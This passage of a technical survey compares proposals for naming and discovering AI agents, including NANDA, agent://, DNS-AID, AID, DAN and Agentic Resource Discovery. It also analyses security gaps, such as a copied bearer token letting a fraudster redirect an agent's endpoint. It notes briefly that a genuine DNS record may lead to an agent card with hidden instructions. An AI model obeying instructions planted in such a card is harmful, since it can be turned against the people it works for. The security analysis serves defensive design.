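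Their account of performance consists of strategies and formulas, such as those for deciding when to copy a record to a second host. In *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum*, Dazzi, Mordacchini and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar search without the AGNTCY software. Their network had 4,096 nodes and 50 skills, and each agent offered one skill. They compared Kademlia with Chord and with Pastry, another hash table of the same generation.

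| | Kademlia | Chord | Pastry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful queries while the network was starting | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Successful queries after a short warm-up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup messages per query after the warm-up | 16.7 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| All messages per query after the warm-up | 12,200 | 7,500 | 3,600 |

Nearly all the traffic came from agents publishing and republishing their entries, rather than from lookups. Kademlia, the type of distributed hash table that AGNTCY chose, sent the most messages. All three types also found an agent every time when nodes kept leaving and rejoining, but Dazzi and colleagues ran that test only once, with five queries.

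A search counted as successful if it returned at least one agent with the right skill. About 80 agents had each skill, and each simulated query was for only one of them. Finding one would be enough for a supplier that needs any translator, but the results do not show how well a supplier could collect quotes from every insurer.

### The NANDA Index

NANDA, a project led from MIT, is based on the view that DNS is too slow for agents that move every few seconds. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) splits the description of an agent in two. The index holds only a small signed record with the agent's identifier, name, an expiry time and up to three URLs. One URL leads to a longer document called AgentFacts, which lists the agent's endpoints, skills, test results and certifications. Acme could change its endpoint by editing the AgentFacts, without changing the index.

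To reach Acme's agent, the supplier's software sends the agent's name to the index, checks the signature on the record it gets back, downloads the AgentFacts, checks their signatures and picks an endpoint. The second URL can point to a copy of the AgentFacts on somebody else's server, so that the host of the copy learns who is looking at it and Acme does not. A company can register its agents in the index directly, or list only its own registry there and answer the queries itself.

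Raskar and colleagues say the index record takes at most 120 bytes and the AgentFacts 1 to 3 kilobytes. Their own example record exceeds the 120-byte limit, because its three URLs alone total 158 characters. Even with only the first URL (56 characters) and the Ed25519 signature they specify (64 bytes), the record would reach 120 bytes, leaving no room for the agent's identifier. They could shorten the URLs or compress the record, but they do not describe how.

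The paper also claims that an issuer could revoke a credential in under a second. Credentials would last less than five minutes, and issuers would publish lists of revoked ones. A client that relied on expiry alone could accept a revoked credential for up to five minutes, so revocation in under a second requires the client to check the list every time it connects. Both the size and the speed are design targets, and the paper reports no experiments testing either.

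AgentFacts do the most of these designs to guard against false claims, because an issuer that the client recognises must sign them. The protection this gives depends on the issuer. In the paper's full example, Salesforce certifies its own translation agent. Acme could likewise certify its own invoice agent, and the supplier would then learn no more than it would from a signed A2A card.

The index does not support search by skill, a limitation Raskar and colleagues accept to keep its records small. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a working version with a website for browsing agents, logins through Google and an interface for programs.

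### A root, registries and resolvers

In September 2026 a team from the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, and Alibaba Cloud presented a design closer to DNS. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a root that keeps a list of approved registries. Each registry checks and lists agents. Resolvers copy the lists from all approved registries and answer searches for agents by skill or name.

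A registry adds its own suffix to whatever identifier the agent already has. With the example suffix `atiagent.cn`, Acme's domain `acme.example` would become `acme.example.atiagent.cn`. The operator of `atiagent.cn` decides where this name leads, although it looks as though Acme controls it. If Acme moved to another registry, the suffix would change.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype by registering and looking up agents on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. Registrations took 58 milliseconds on average and queries took 25, though the slowest 1% of queries took 165 milliseconds or more. The system handled over 19,000 registrations and 29,000 queries per second. The registration time supposedly includes a check that the applicant can publish a DNS record. New records often take minutes to spread, so the test records were presumably already in place. The team did not measure whether the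 resolver returned suitable agents.

### Compared with FIPA's directories

| Design | Who runs it | What a publisher must prove | Search by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA directory facilitator | each platform; searches pass between them | whatever the platform requires | exact match |
| MCP Registry | one project; others copy it | control of a GitHub account or domain | left to marketplaces |
| Agent Name Service, 2025 | a registry with its own authorities | identity, under the registry's rules | only to narrow a search by name |
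| Agent Name Service, 2026 | a registration authority and a log | control of a domain | left to independent services |
| AGNTCY directory | the participants together | nothing; signing is optional | fixed tree of skills |
| NANDA Index | an index linked to companies' registries | a signature from a recognised issuer | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | a root, many registries, many resolvers | control of a domain or other identifier | yes |

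The clearest improvement over FIPA is in controlling who may use a name. In most of the newer designs, a stranger can at least confirm that a domain's holder made the entry.

These systems do less to check what an entry claims. An insurer that controls its own domain can list any skill and still pass the domain check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still give unsafe answers or misuse its tools. NANDA's outside issuers could help, but somebody has to set them up and pay them to test agents, and buyers have to know which issuers to trust.

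Most of the newer designs put expiry dates on their entries, which FIPA's 2001 directory did not. Expiry removes the entry of an agent whose owner has forgotten about it, but not that of a broken agent whose renewal software is still running. The MCP figures suggest that neglected entries are common. A registry could find these by testing each endpoint regularly, but this would create much more traffic.

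There are now two ways to deal with mismatched vocabulary, and both are imperfect. AGNTCY's tree gives everyone the same terms, as FIPA's ontologies were meant to, but organisations may add their own branches. If Acme lists `acme.invoice-approval` and the supplier searches for `finance.invoices.approval`, the search won't find Acme's listing, and the same would have happened with FIPA. Free-text descriptions avoid this problem if a language model does the matching, but none of the performance figures above measures how often it would pick the right agent. A test with real requests and known correct answers would be more useful to a supplier than another measurement of speed.

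The designers disagree most about control. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* that a central registry creates a single point of failure and ties users to one vendor, and they recommend NANDA and AGNTCY for open networks. Several of them helped design those systems. UDDI's closure lends their argument some support, but decentralised designs keep some central parts. AGNTCY's optional signatures rely on Sigstore, a signing service with a public log. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the root can cut off a whole registry, including every honest agent in it. In the second Agent Name Service, one organisation may run both the authority and the log, which would let it add false entries. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's root hash on an independent public ledger, which would stop the operator from backdating entries but not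 from making new false ones.

For Acme, what is left if the operator disappears may matter more. If the MCP Registry closed, a supplier that had stored `example.acme/invoice-approver` could still tell that the tool came from acme.example and look there. A NANDA identifier such as `nanda:550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-4466554400` would be useless without the index, like UDDI's keys. Agentic Resource Discovery and several DNS drafts of 2026 therefore have companies publish their entries under their own domains.

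## January 2026: The agent:// proposal to separate an agent's name from its address

In January 2026, Rodriguez, an independent researcher, proposed giving each agent a fixed name and recording its current endpoint in a distributed hash table. Rodriguez attributes failures like the invoice agent's broken URL to a general fault in agent systems, which use location as identity. A2A identifies an agent by the URL of its card, MCP identifies a server by its endpoint, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, identifies a tool by its path in the Python code.

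The criticism applies best to A2A, because a client can recognise an unsigned card only by the address where it found the card. It applies less well to the MCP Registry, where names stay the same when an endpoint changes, as FIPA's did. It also applies less well to Python paths, which show where code sits in a library, not which machine runs it.

A second example concerns search. A purchasing agent needs a quote for shipping hazardous materials, and it knows neither which carriers offer one nor where their agents run. From failures like these, Rodriguez derives five requirements:

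1. **Topology independence:** the name stays the same when the agent moves to another host, provider or region.
2. **Capability semantics:** a client can search for agents by what they do.
3. **Decentralised resolution:** nobody has to depend on a single registry.
4. **Organisational scoping:** a client can limit a search to one organisation's agents, or deliberately widen it.
5. **Verifiable claims:** an agent that claims authority over transactions up to $10,000 must present proof signed by someone the verifier trusts.

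### The parts of the name

Acme's agent might have this name:

```
agent://acme.example/workflow/approval/invoice/llm_01h455vb4pex5vsknk084sn02q
```

The trust root, `acme.example`, is the organisation that vouches for the agent with its key. The capability path, `workflow/approval/invoice`, describes the agent's job from general to specific, in up to 32 segments. Each organisation chooses its own paths.

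The agent identifier starts with a type. Rodriguez defines seven, including `llm` for a language model, `rule` for a rule-based program and `human`, and companies can add others. The 26 characters after the underscore encode a 128-bit number that begins with the time of creation and is otherwise mostly random. Two departments at Acme can therefore create identifiers without consulting each other, and sorting the identifiers lists the agents in order of creation. Outsiders can also read the creation date from the identifier. The characters above, taken from the paper's example, decode to 30 June 2023.

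Two names denote the same agent if they are identical after software has put them into a standard form. The software lowercases `agent` and the domain, removes a final dot from the domain, and drops any query (the part after `?`) or fragment (the part after `#`). So `AGENT://Acme.example/…?version=2` and `agent://acme.example/…` match if the rest is the same. The software keeps any port, so a name with `acme.example:443` denotes a different agent from one with `acme.example`, even though 443 is HTTPS's default port.

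### Registration and lookup

To register, Acme's agent stores a record with its name, its endpoints, a signed token, the time of registration and an expiry time. The record's key is the SHA-256 hash of the trust root and the path.

Hashing makes searches by category difficult, because the hash of `acme.example/workflow` has no visible relation to the hash of `acme.example/workflow/approval`. A client that knows only the broader path cannot work out the keys below it. The agent therefore writes the same record under its own path and under every ancestor:

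```
SHA-256("acme.example/workflow")
SHA-256("acme.example/workflow/approval")
SHA-256("acme.example/workflow/approval/invoice")
```

A path with d segments needs d writes, so a three-segment path needs three. Kademlia then copies each record to several nodes, so with 20 copies per key the network would hold 60 copies of Acme's record. The agent has to repeat all three writes whenever it renews its registration or moves. This design multiplies the publishing traffic that already dominated the simulation by Dazzi and colleagues.

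The extra writes correct an error in the paper's first version, where Rodriguez had each agent write one record and expected a search to query the keys of all the paths below. A client could not have computed those keys.

A supplier that wants any approval agent at Acme hashes `acme.example/workflow/approval`, looks up that key and receives every record at or below that path. If it wants only agents at exactly that path, it discards the records below it. The key does not include the agent identifier, so even a supplier that knows an agent's full name has to download all of these records and pick out the right one.

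If Acme moves its agent and one of the three writes fails, a search at that write's level returns the old endpoint until the record expires. Rodriguez leaves this problem to whoever builds the network, and gives no limit on how long a new endpoint takes to spread. Broad keys such as `acme.example/workflow` collect the records of every agent in that branch, so a company with thousands of agents would have to split up the records.

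### The token and the nine checks

The signed token is an attestation in PASETO, a format for signed messages whose version 4 allows only one signature algorithm for public tokens. An attacker therefore cannot trick the verifier into using a weaker one. Acme's token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "acme.example",
  "agent_uri": "agent://acme.example/workflow/approval/invoice/llm_01h455vb4pex5vsknk084sn02q",
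  "iat": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "exp": "2026-12-31T09:00:00Z",
  "capabilities": ["workflow/approval/invoice"]
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the agent's name, the times of issue and expiry, and what the agent may do. An optional `aud` field limits the token to one audience, such as a particular supplier. To verify the token, the supplier's software:

1. splits the agent's name into trust root, path and identifier;
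2. fetches Acme's public key from `https://acme.example/.well-known/agent-keys.json`, or uses a stored copy;
3. checks the signature with that key;
4. checks that the token has not expired;
5. checks that the issuer is the trust root in the name, including any port;
6. checks that the token contains this agent's full name;
7. checks that every capability in the token equals the path in the name or lies below it;
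8. checks that at least one capability covers what the supplier wants the agent to do;
9. checks, if the token has an audience, that the supplier is that audience.

The January version had seven checks and accepted a capability broader than the agent's path, such as all of `workflow`. Under the revised rules, a token for `workflow/approval` covers `workflow/approval/invoice` but not `workflow/review` or `workflow/approvals`.

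None of the nine checks concerns the endpoint. The token does not contain an endpoint, so Acme can move the agent without issuing a new token. It does not contain the agent's key either, so anyone with a copy can present it. The Docs.rs documentation for Rodriguez's Rust token library describes it as a bearer token, with the expiry time limiting reuse. Acme also puts the token in the hash table, where anybody can read it.

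A fraudster could therefore copy Acme's record, replace the endpoint with one on its own server, and store the result under the same three keys. All nine checks would pass because the name and token would be genuine. The nodes that store records also check tokens, but they could not distinguish the fraud from a real migration, in which Acme also sends the old token with a new endpoint. Rodriguez argues that an attacker who manipulates the hash table can hide agents but cannot get an unauthorised one accepted. This is true of forged tokens, but apparently not of copied ones. The paper's worked example mentions a "signed record", but the record as defined contains no signature except the token's. The token in that example lasts 30 days, so the fraud could last up to a month.

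The supplier could protect itself by accepting only endpoints under acme.example, for which the fraudster has no certificate, but Acme could then no longer run the agent under a cloud provider's hostname. The supplier could also insist on a token that names the supplier as its audience, which Acme would send privately. Rodriguez recommends such tokens for financial approvals. But a token without an audience also passes the checks, so the supplier would have to add its own rule requiring one.

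*Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (ARDP)* (Pioli, 2026), a draft published the following month, closes this gap at registration by having the agent sign the whole registration, endpoints included, together with a number that the server has just issued. A fraudster who copied an old signature could not attach it to a new endpoint.

### The evaluation

To test whether capability paths can describe real work, Rodriguez collected 369 tool definitions from five sources and converted each into a path by fixed rules. LangChain supplied 163, CrewAI 107, MCP 79, AutoGen 12 and smolagents 8. Every tool got a valid, unique path.

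This test is easy to pass, because almost any tool name becomes a valid path once software lowercases it and replaces odd characters with hyphens. It does not show that a stranger would guess the path when searching. All the paths had two segments, such as `github/create-issue`, so deeper hierarchies went untested. Each path also named a single tool, whereas an agent may do several jobs. Reducing each path to one segment still produced no collisions.

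In a separate test on 196 invented entries, which included deliberate duplicates and variant spellings, there were 23 groups of colliding paths with the hierarchy and 20 without it. Rodriguez had reported in January that the hierarchy prevents collisions that a flat list cannot. The revised paper withdraws this claim and suggests adding the source to the path instead.

To test lookup, a program generated 10,000 registrations in 50 categories and ran 1,000 queries. Each query returned every registration it should have and nothing else, for a precision and recall of 1.0. Prefix searches returned 128 records on average and exact searches 39. The program worked out the correct answers from the same paths it had registered, so the perfect score shows only that the index has no bug. Rodriguez now calls the result expected, but the first version presented it as the answer to whether the search finds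 agents "that can actually handle a task".

The index ran in the memory of one program. Rodriguez first wrote that the implementation builds on libp2p, a toolkit for peer-to-peer networks, but the revised text describes an interface that could accept libp2p later. As a result, nobody has measured how the scheme behaves when nodes leave, copies differ or Acme's key file is unreachable.

Software parsed even the longest permitted name, 512 characters, in under 7 microseconds. Parsing time would matter little in practice, because a lookup among a million nodes would take about 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds at the 10 milliseconds per network exchange that Rodriguez assumes. That is roughly 30,000 times as long as the parsing.

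### How independent the name is

Moving an agent to a new host does not change its name, because the name contains no endpoint. A URL under Acme's own domain could also stay the same after the move.

The name still depends on acme.example. A supplier that has never dealt with Acme needs the key file on that website to verify anything, and if the site is down, only suppliers that have stored the key can keep verifying. Rodriguez also permits an IP address or a port in the trust root, for private networks and testing. The parsing library's manual on Docs.rs, *agent-uri*, includes the example `api.example.com:8080`. An agent with such a name gets a new identity when the port changes.

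If Acme changes its domain, all its agents count as new agents. Rodriguez defends this by arguing that a new authority should vouch for them again. That makes more sense after a sale than after a rebrand, when the same people run the same agent under a new domain.

A change of job has the same effect. If Acme's agent starts to approve expense claims as well as invoices, the path `workflow/approval/invoice` no longer describes it, so Acme has to give it a new path, identifier and token. The auditor then finds two names for one continuously running program, which is the confusion the scheme was meant to end. Rodriguez accepts this so that a name always stands for one capability, and suggests that a future token could include the agent's previous name.

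Acme could avoid the problem by choosing the broader path `workflow/approval` from the start and listing invoices as a capability in the token. Adding expenses would then require a new token but not a new name. However, the agent would register under `workflow/approval` and `workflow`, so a supplier that searched for `workflow/approval/invoice` would not find it.

### Searching across companies

Because the trust root is part of every key, a client can search only companies it has already named. The purchasing agent that needs a hazardous-materials quote still cannot search all carriers at once. It would have to list the carriers' domains, look up each one separately, and know which path each carrier had chosen. Rodriguez acknowledges this limit and leaves the choice of trust roots to other directories.

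The paper also reports that without the trust root in the key, searches return agents from unrelated organisations, which Rodriguez calls pollution. That description is right for a supplier looking for Acme, but the purchasing agent needs those results. AGNTCY's directory instead uses one shared tree of skills and leaves the company out of the key.

Organisations may use different paths for the same capability, so Rodriguez proposes that industry groups publish lists of equivalent paths, stating for example that `acme.com/workflow/approval` means the same as `globex.com/process/authorize`. Somebody would have to maintain these lists, as with FIPA's vocabularies, though a search would still work without them.

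The restriction to named companies also weakens the case for the hash table. A supplier that knows acme.example, and must contact it for the key anyway, could ask the same website for a list of Acme's agents. The hash table would still help when the website was down, but it needs companies to run nodes. Rodriguez suggests three possible motives without choosing one: a node may serve only those who serve it in return, companies may put down a deposit, or they may want others to find their agents.

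### The comparison with other schemes

Rodriguez rates seven schemes against the five requirements. Three of them have not appeared earlier in this report. Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) are a web standard for names whose holders prove control with cryptographic keys. DNS-SD lists network services in DNS records, and Consul is a directory of services for a company's own systems.

| Scheme | Independent of location | Search by capability | No single registry | Scoping by organisation | Verifiable claims |
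|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA directory facilitator | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A2A | no | no | no | no | no |
| DIDs | yes | no | yes | no | partly |
| DNS-SD | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Consul | no | partly | no | no | no |
| NANDA Index | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| agent:// | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Several of the marks given to the other systems are too harsh. A client can fetch an A2A card from Acme's website without a registry, and Acme can sign the card, so two of A2A's five failures are doubtful. FIPA's facilitators could also forward searches to one another, and DNS-SD inherits delegation from DNS.

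The last row is too favourable. A client can search by capability only within a company it has already named, and the network without a single registry does not yet exist. The proposal does not meet the fifth requirement even in the example given for it, because the token has no field for an amount such as $10,000. Acme could add a segment like `up-to-10000` to a capability, but the checks only compare text, so a request for `up-to-6000` would not match.

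The table in the January version did not include NANDA, and Rodriguez called agent:// the first scheme to meet all five requirements. The revised version adds NANDA as the closest rival but treats the two as complementary, with agent:// supplying the names for an index like NANDA's.

### Other proposals with the same prefix

At least three other proposals use agent names that begin with `agent:`. In Pioli's format, Acme's agent would be `agent:approver@acme.example`, which is close to its FIPA name. The part before the @ is case-sensitive, so `Approver` would be a different agent. The name doesn't include a capability, so Acme could change the agent's job without renaming it. Pioli treats the prefix as internal to the protocol and does not register it as a URI scheme.

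Two further drafts use `agent://` itself. Narvaneni and Ravi (2026), in *The agent URI Scheme and Verifiable Agent Identity*, would call the agent `agent://acme.example/approver`. Software converts this name directly into the address `https://acme.example/.well-known/agent/approver`, where it finds a file with the agent's public keys and links to its A2A card, so the scheme needs no hash table. They acknowledge that, without a separate DID, such an identity lasts only as long as its owner controls the domain. Their proposal is older than Rodriguez's. In April 2025, Fenton (2025) advised Narvaneni, in a reply on an IETF mailing list, on how to present an early version.

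In *The 'agent' Uniform Resource Identifier (URI) Scheme and Cryptographic Attestation Protocol* (Kanojia, 2026), software fetches `/.well-known/agent.json` from the domain and compares the signing key with one in DNS. The path in the name does not affect which file is fetched, so two agents at acme.example would lead to the same document. A2A clients written before version 0.3 also look for agent cards at that address.

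Both drafts request permanent registration of `agent` with IANA, which keeps the official list of URI schemes. According to the IETF's *Guidelines and Registration Procedures for URI Schemes*, one purpose of the list is to discourage separate uses of the same name. Until one proposal prevails, a program that receives an `agent://` name has no way to determine which rules apply. The name `agent://acme.example/approver` is invalid under Rodriguez's rules because it has no identifier at the end. The long name of Acme's agent is invalid under Narvaneni and Ravi's rules because it contains an underscore. Kanojia's rules allow both names and lead to the same file for both.

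## 2026: Records and catalogues published under a domain name

All three `agent://` proposals put a domain name after the prefix, and two of them work by fetching a file from that domain. Several other 2026 proposals need no new prefix. They all let whoever controls acme.example declare which agents are Acme's. Acme publishes the declaration itself, so it needs nobody's approval, and a supplier can be fairly sure that the declaration comes from Acme. The proposals differ mainly in whether Acme puts the declaration in a DNS record or in a file on its website.

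### DNS-AID: a service record for each agent

SVCB ("service binding") is an existing type of DNS record that gives the host on which a service runs and the settings for connecting to it. Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *DNS for AI Discovery*, propose using it for agents, under the name DNS-AID. Acme's record might look like this:

```
approver.acme.example. 3600 IN SVCB 1 acme.cloud-one.example. (
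    alpn="a2a" port=443
    well-known=agent-card.json
    cap-sha256=<hash of the agent card> )
```

The agent's name is `approver.acme.example`, and it currently runs at `acme.cloud-one.example`. The record also gives the protocol and the file under `/.well-known/` that contains the agent card. Other computers may reuse the record for 3600 seconds, or one hour.

If Acme switches providers, it replaces `cloud-one` with `cloud-two`, and within about an hour suppliers reach the new host under the old name. This works only if the endpoints in the card also use Acme's own hostnames.

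The hash in the DNS record protects the card from tampering. An intruder on Acme's web server could edit the card but not the DNS record, unless the same password gives access to both, and the supplier's software must refuse a card that does not match the hash. However, Acme has to update DNS every time it edits the card. For up to an hour afterwards, suppliers that still hold the old record would reject the new card, unless Acme publishes it at a new location and leaves the old card in place.

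A supplier that knows Acme but not the name of its agent can query `_index._agents.acme.example` to find a host with a list of Acme's agents. Mozley and colleagues do not define the list's format or the protocol for reading it, so the supplier's software might find the list but be unable to use it. They also leave searches across organisations to other services.

Early versions of the scheme put each agent's record below `_agents`. Since May 2026, an organisation may keep names there only as aliases that redirect to the main record, but Jimenez and colleagues still describe the earlier layout in their July 2026 survey.

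### What DNSSEC and DANE add

Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker who can tamper with the supplier's DNS traffic could replace Acme's record with a false one. DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, prevents this with a chain of signatures. Acme signs its records, the operator of .example signs a fingerprint of Acme's key, and the root signs a fingerprint of the operator's key. Software that knows the root's public key can check the whole chain.

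Without DNSSEC, the damage a false record could do depends on what the record contains. Under the general rules for SVCB, software that looks up `approver.acme.example` requires a certificate for that name even if the record sends it to another host, and an attacker would not have one. If the record instead contains a complete URL, the software requires a certificate for the host in the URL, and an attacker can easily get one for its own host.

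DANE uses DNSSEC to check certificates. Normally, any certificate authority that the supplier's software trusts could issue a certificate for acme.example by mistake or after a break-in. With DANE, Acme publishes a fingerprint of its certificate or public key in a DNS record called TLSA, and the supplier's software rejects a server whose certificate or key doesn't match it. The TLSA record must be signed with DNSSEC, or an attacker could replace the fingerprint too.

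Mozley and colleagues do not recommend requiring TLSA records on the open internet, because few sites publish them. By default, the software uses a TLSA record if it finds one and otherwise does the ordinary certificate check. They also warn that a genuine record may lead to a malicious or compromised agent, or to a card with hidden instructions.

### Agent Identity and Discovery: one line of text

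A simpler scheme, which Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, describes, needs only a text record at a fixed place:

```
_agent.acme.example. 300 IN TXT (
    "v=aid2;p=a2a;u=https://agents.acme.example/a2a/rpc;"
    "k=<public key>;s=Acme invoice approver" )
```

The fields give the version, the protocol, the endpoint, a public key and a short description. Nearly every DNS provider supports text records, but some providers' control panels do not offer SVCB. According to Nemethi, people have been using the scheme since mid-2025, and it has software libraries in six languages. Agent Community's *AID* shows a live record that anyone can look up with a standard DNS tool.

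Each host can have only one agent, so Acme would need a separate host, such as `returns.acme.example`, for its returns agent. If the software finds two valid records of the same version, it must stop instead of choosing one. If a host has no record, the software must not try the parent domain.

The public key lets the supplier's software check that the endpoint belongs with the record. The software sends a random challenge, and the endpoint returns it in a response signed with the matching private key. The signature also covers the URL and expires within five minutes, so an attacker cannot reuse it at another URL or after that time.

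This proof can succeed even when the agent does not serve the domain that lists it. Suppose a payment firm, quickpay.example, publishes a record with Acme's endpoint and Acme's public key. Acme's server will sign the challenge as usual, and the supplier may conclude that Acme's agent works for Quickpay. In Nemethi's remedy, the supplier's software includes the domain it looked up, and Acme's server signs only if it serves that domain. By default, the software still accepts a proof without the domain, so the remedy works only if the supplier requires the domain. Nemethi expects this requirement to become standard in the next major version.

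Acme can change hosts without changing its key, by editing only the endpoint in its record. Nemethi recommends that other computers keep the record for only 5 to 15 minutes. As Nemethi notes, a new key shows only that the key changed. Acme may have replaced it as routine maintenance, or an intruder may have taken over Acme's DNS. A supplier that has stored the old key can issue a warning or refuse to connect.

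The record can also name a program for the client to download and run on its own machine, such as `docker:grafana/mcp:latest`. Anyone who controls the DNS record could therefore run their own code on that machine. To guard against this, the client must show the user the full command and get their consent before the first run, and again if the command changes.

### DAN: two new record types from Verisign

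Verisign, which operates the .com domain, proposes new types of DNS record instead of adapting old ones. In the scheme that Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, set out, Acme would publish:

```
acme.example. 60 IN AIINDEX (
    approver._agents.acme.example.
    returns._agents.acme.example. )

approver._agents.acme.example. 60 IN AIDISCA (
    2 3 1 1
    "invoice-approval"
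    "https://agents.acme.example/a2a/rpc"
    <hash of the server's public key> )
```

The first record lists the agents that Acme wants strangers to find, and the second describes one of them. The second record's first number, 2, stands for A2A. The next three are DANE settings, which here mean that the last field is a SHA-256 hash of the server's public key. Acme made up the label `invoice-approval` because the scheme has no common vocabulary.

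Seethiraju and colleagues put everything into one record. If the endpoint and the key were in separate records, one request could succeed while the other failed, leaving the supplier's software with only one of them. They report that in at least 90% of the cases they analysed, the necessary data took up less than half of the recommended maximum size of a DNS reply.

The scheme requires DNSSEC, and software must ignore any record that fails the check. This gives the supplier more certainty than the other two schemes, but excludes every company that hasn't set up DNSSEC. IANA would also have to assign the new record types, and DNS providers would have to support them. CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* reports that Verisign has announced a royalty-free licence for the scheme.

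| | DNS-AID | Agent Identity and Discovery | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record type | SVCB, existing | TXT, existing | two new types |
| Place of Acme's record | `approver.acme.example` | `_agent.acme.example` | `approver._agents.acme.example` |
| Several agents on one domain | yes, with a list in an undefined format | one for each host | yes, with a list of names |
| Information about skills | a pointer to the card and its hash | up to 60 bytes of text | short labels |
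| DNSSEC | recommended | depends on the client's settings | compulsory |
| Extra check on the endpoint | DANE, optional | signed answer to a challenge, if the record has a key | DANE, compulsory |

Two DNS-AID authors work at Infoblox, which sells DNS products. Infoblox and Verisign would both gain from agents that depend on DNS. That may help explain why DNS firms are so active here, though it does not count against the designs. A supplier cannot use any of the three schemes to find a freight insurer whose domain it does not know.

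### did:web, did:wba and the Agent Network Protocol

A company can also publish its agent's key on its website. Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs), which Rodriguez compared with `agent://`, come in many varieties, and each has its own rule for getting from the name to the holder's keys. In the variety called did:web, the rule is to turn the name into a web address:

| Identifier | File that contains the keys |
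|---|---|
| `did:web:acme.example` | `https://acme.example/.well-known/did.json` |
| `did:web:acme.example:agents:approver` | `https://acme.example/agents/approver/did.json` |

The file can also list endpoints, so Acme can move its agent by editing the file. Although it is called "decentralized", the identifier depends on DNS and on Acme's web server. The file keeps no history, so a supplier cannot tell from it whether the keys have changed.

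The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, uses a related variety called did:wba, which also leads to a file on a website. An agent can use it to log in to another company's service. The supplier's agent signs its request, and Acme's server fetches the supplier's file and checks the signature. Acme does not have to give the supplier a secret in advance, which the A2A login described earlier requires. Acme still has to decide whether to accept invoices from the holder of that domain.

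Under the protocol, a company lists its agents in a file at `/.well-known/agent-descriptions` so that others can find them. According to Jimenez and colleagues, search services can collect these files, and agents can also submit their addresses to a service. The protocol does not set expiry dates for the entries. It also does not define how search services exchange them, so each service finds only the agents listed in files it has collected and those that have submitted their addresses to it.

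### Agentic Resource Discovery: the catalogue

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) combines a file on each company's website with a standard way to search these files across companies. An early draft, Agent Finder (2026), appeared on 5 May. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Hugging Face, published ARD on 17 June.

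Acme would put a file like this at `https://acme.example/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`:

```json
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": {
    "displayName": "Acme",
    "identifier": "did:web:acme.example"
  },
  "entries": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:acme.example:finance:approver",
      "displayName": "Acme Invoice Approver",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "https://acme.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
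      "description": "Approves or rejects supplier invoices.",
      "representativeQueries": [
        "get an invoice approved by Acme",
        "find out whether Acme will pay a bill"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `type` field shows that the entry leads to an A2A agent card. Other types cover MCP servers, packaged skills, further catalogues and search services. The 28 May version of *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) requires each entry to contain either a link to the description or, in a field called `data`, the description itself. One of the specification's own examples breaks this rule by putting the description in a field called `inline`.

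The identifier is a URN made up of Acme's domain, an optional category and the agent's name. It does not contain an endpoint, so it stays the same when the agent moves to another host. The project changed the prefix from `urn:ai` to `urn:air` because URN rules do not let a project like this one register a two-letter namespace.

Agentic Resource Discovery's *ARD Specification*, version 0.91 of 26 August, changes catalogue entries to JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which field names can refer to published definitions. For example, an insurers' association could define a field for the countries its members cover, and search services could use it without a change to ARD. Catalogues written for earlier versions remain valid.

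Search services can find Acme's catalogue at its fixed address. Acme can also point to it from its home page, from a DNS record, or from `robots.txt`, a website's file of instructions for search engine crawlers.

### The search call and referrals

The catalogue helps mainly once a search service, which ARD calls a registry, has collected it. A site owner explains in *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* (dri.es) that an ordinary list of a site's interfaces helps only agents that have already found the site. ARD, unlike A2A, therefore requires every registry to support the same search call.

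To find a freight insurer, the supplier's software might send:

```
POST /search
{
  "query": {
    "text": "insure a freight shipment to Norway",
    "filter": {
      "type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"],
      "trustManifest.attestations.type": ["SOC2-Type2"]
    }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

The registry compares the text with the entries, including their sample queries, and can match "freight" with "cargo" if it uses a language model or a similar method. The filters require exact matches, and here they limit the results to A2A agents whose entries list a SOC 2 report, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. FIPA's directories offered only exact matching.

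Each result contains an entry, the registry it came from, and a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the query. Bu and colleagues forbid software to treat the score as a measure of trust or safety. The filter can also mislead, because a publisher writes the attestation's type into its own catalogue and links to a document. An insurer could therefore list a SOC 2 report that it does not have. Unless the registry checks the reports, the supplier has to open the document and contact the auditor.

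No registry will have collected every catalogue, so the call includes a setting for how to involve others, which Agent Finder describes:

- With `auto`, the registry queries other registries and merges their results with its own.
- With `referrals`, it returns its own results and a list of other registries that the supplier's software can query.
- With `none`, it searches only its own entries.

`auto` resembles FIPA's forwarded searches, but in the May version the call has no equivalent of FIPA's limit on the number of steps, so the supplier cannot control how far its query travels. With `referrals`, the supplier decides which registry to contact next and can leave out any registry it wants to keep its plans from.

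ARD can also work on top of other directories. AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026) describes an ARD search service over AGNTCY's distributed directory, which would let a supplier search the directory without software for its hash table.

### Checking the publisher, and the circularity problem

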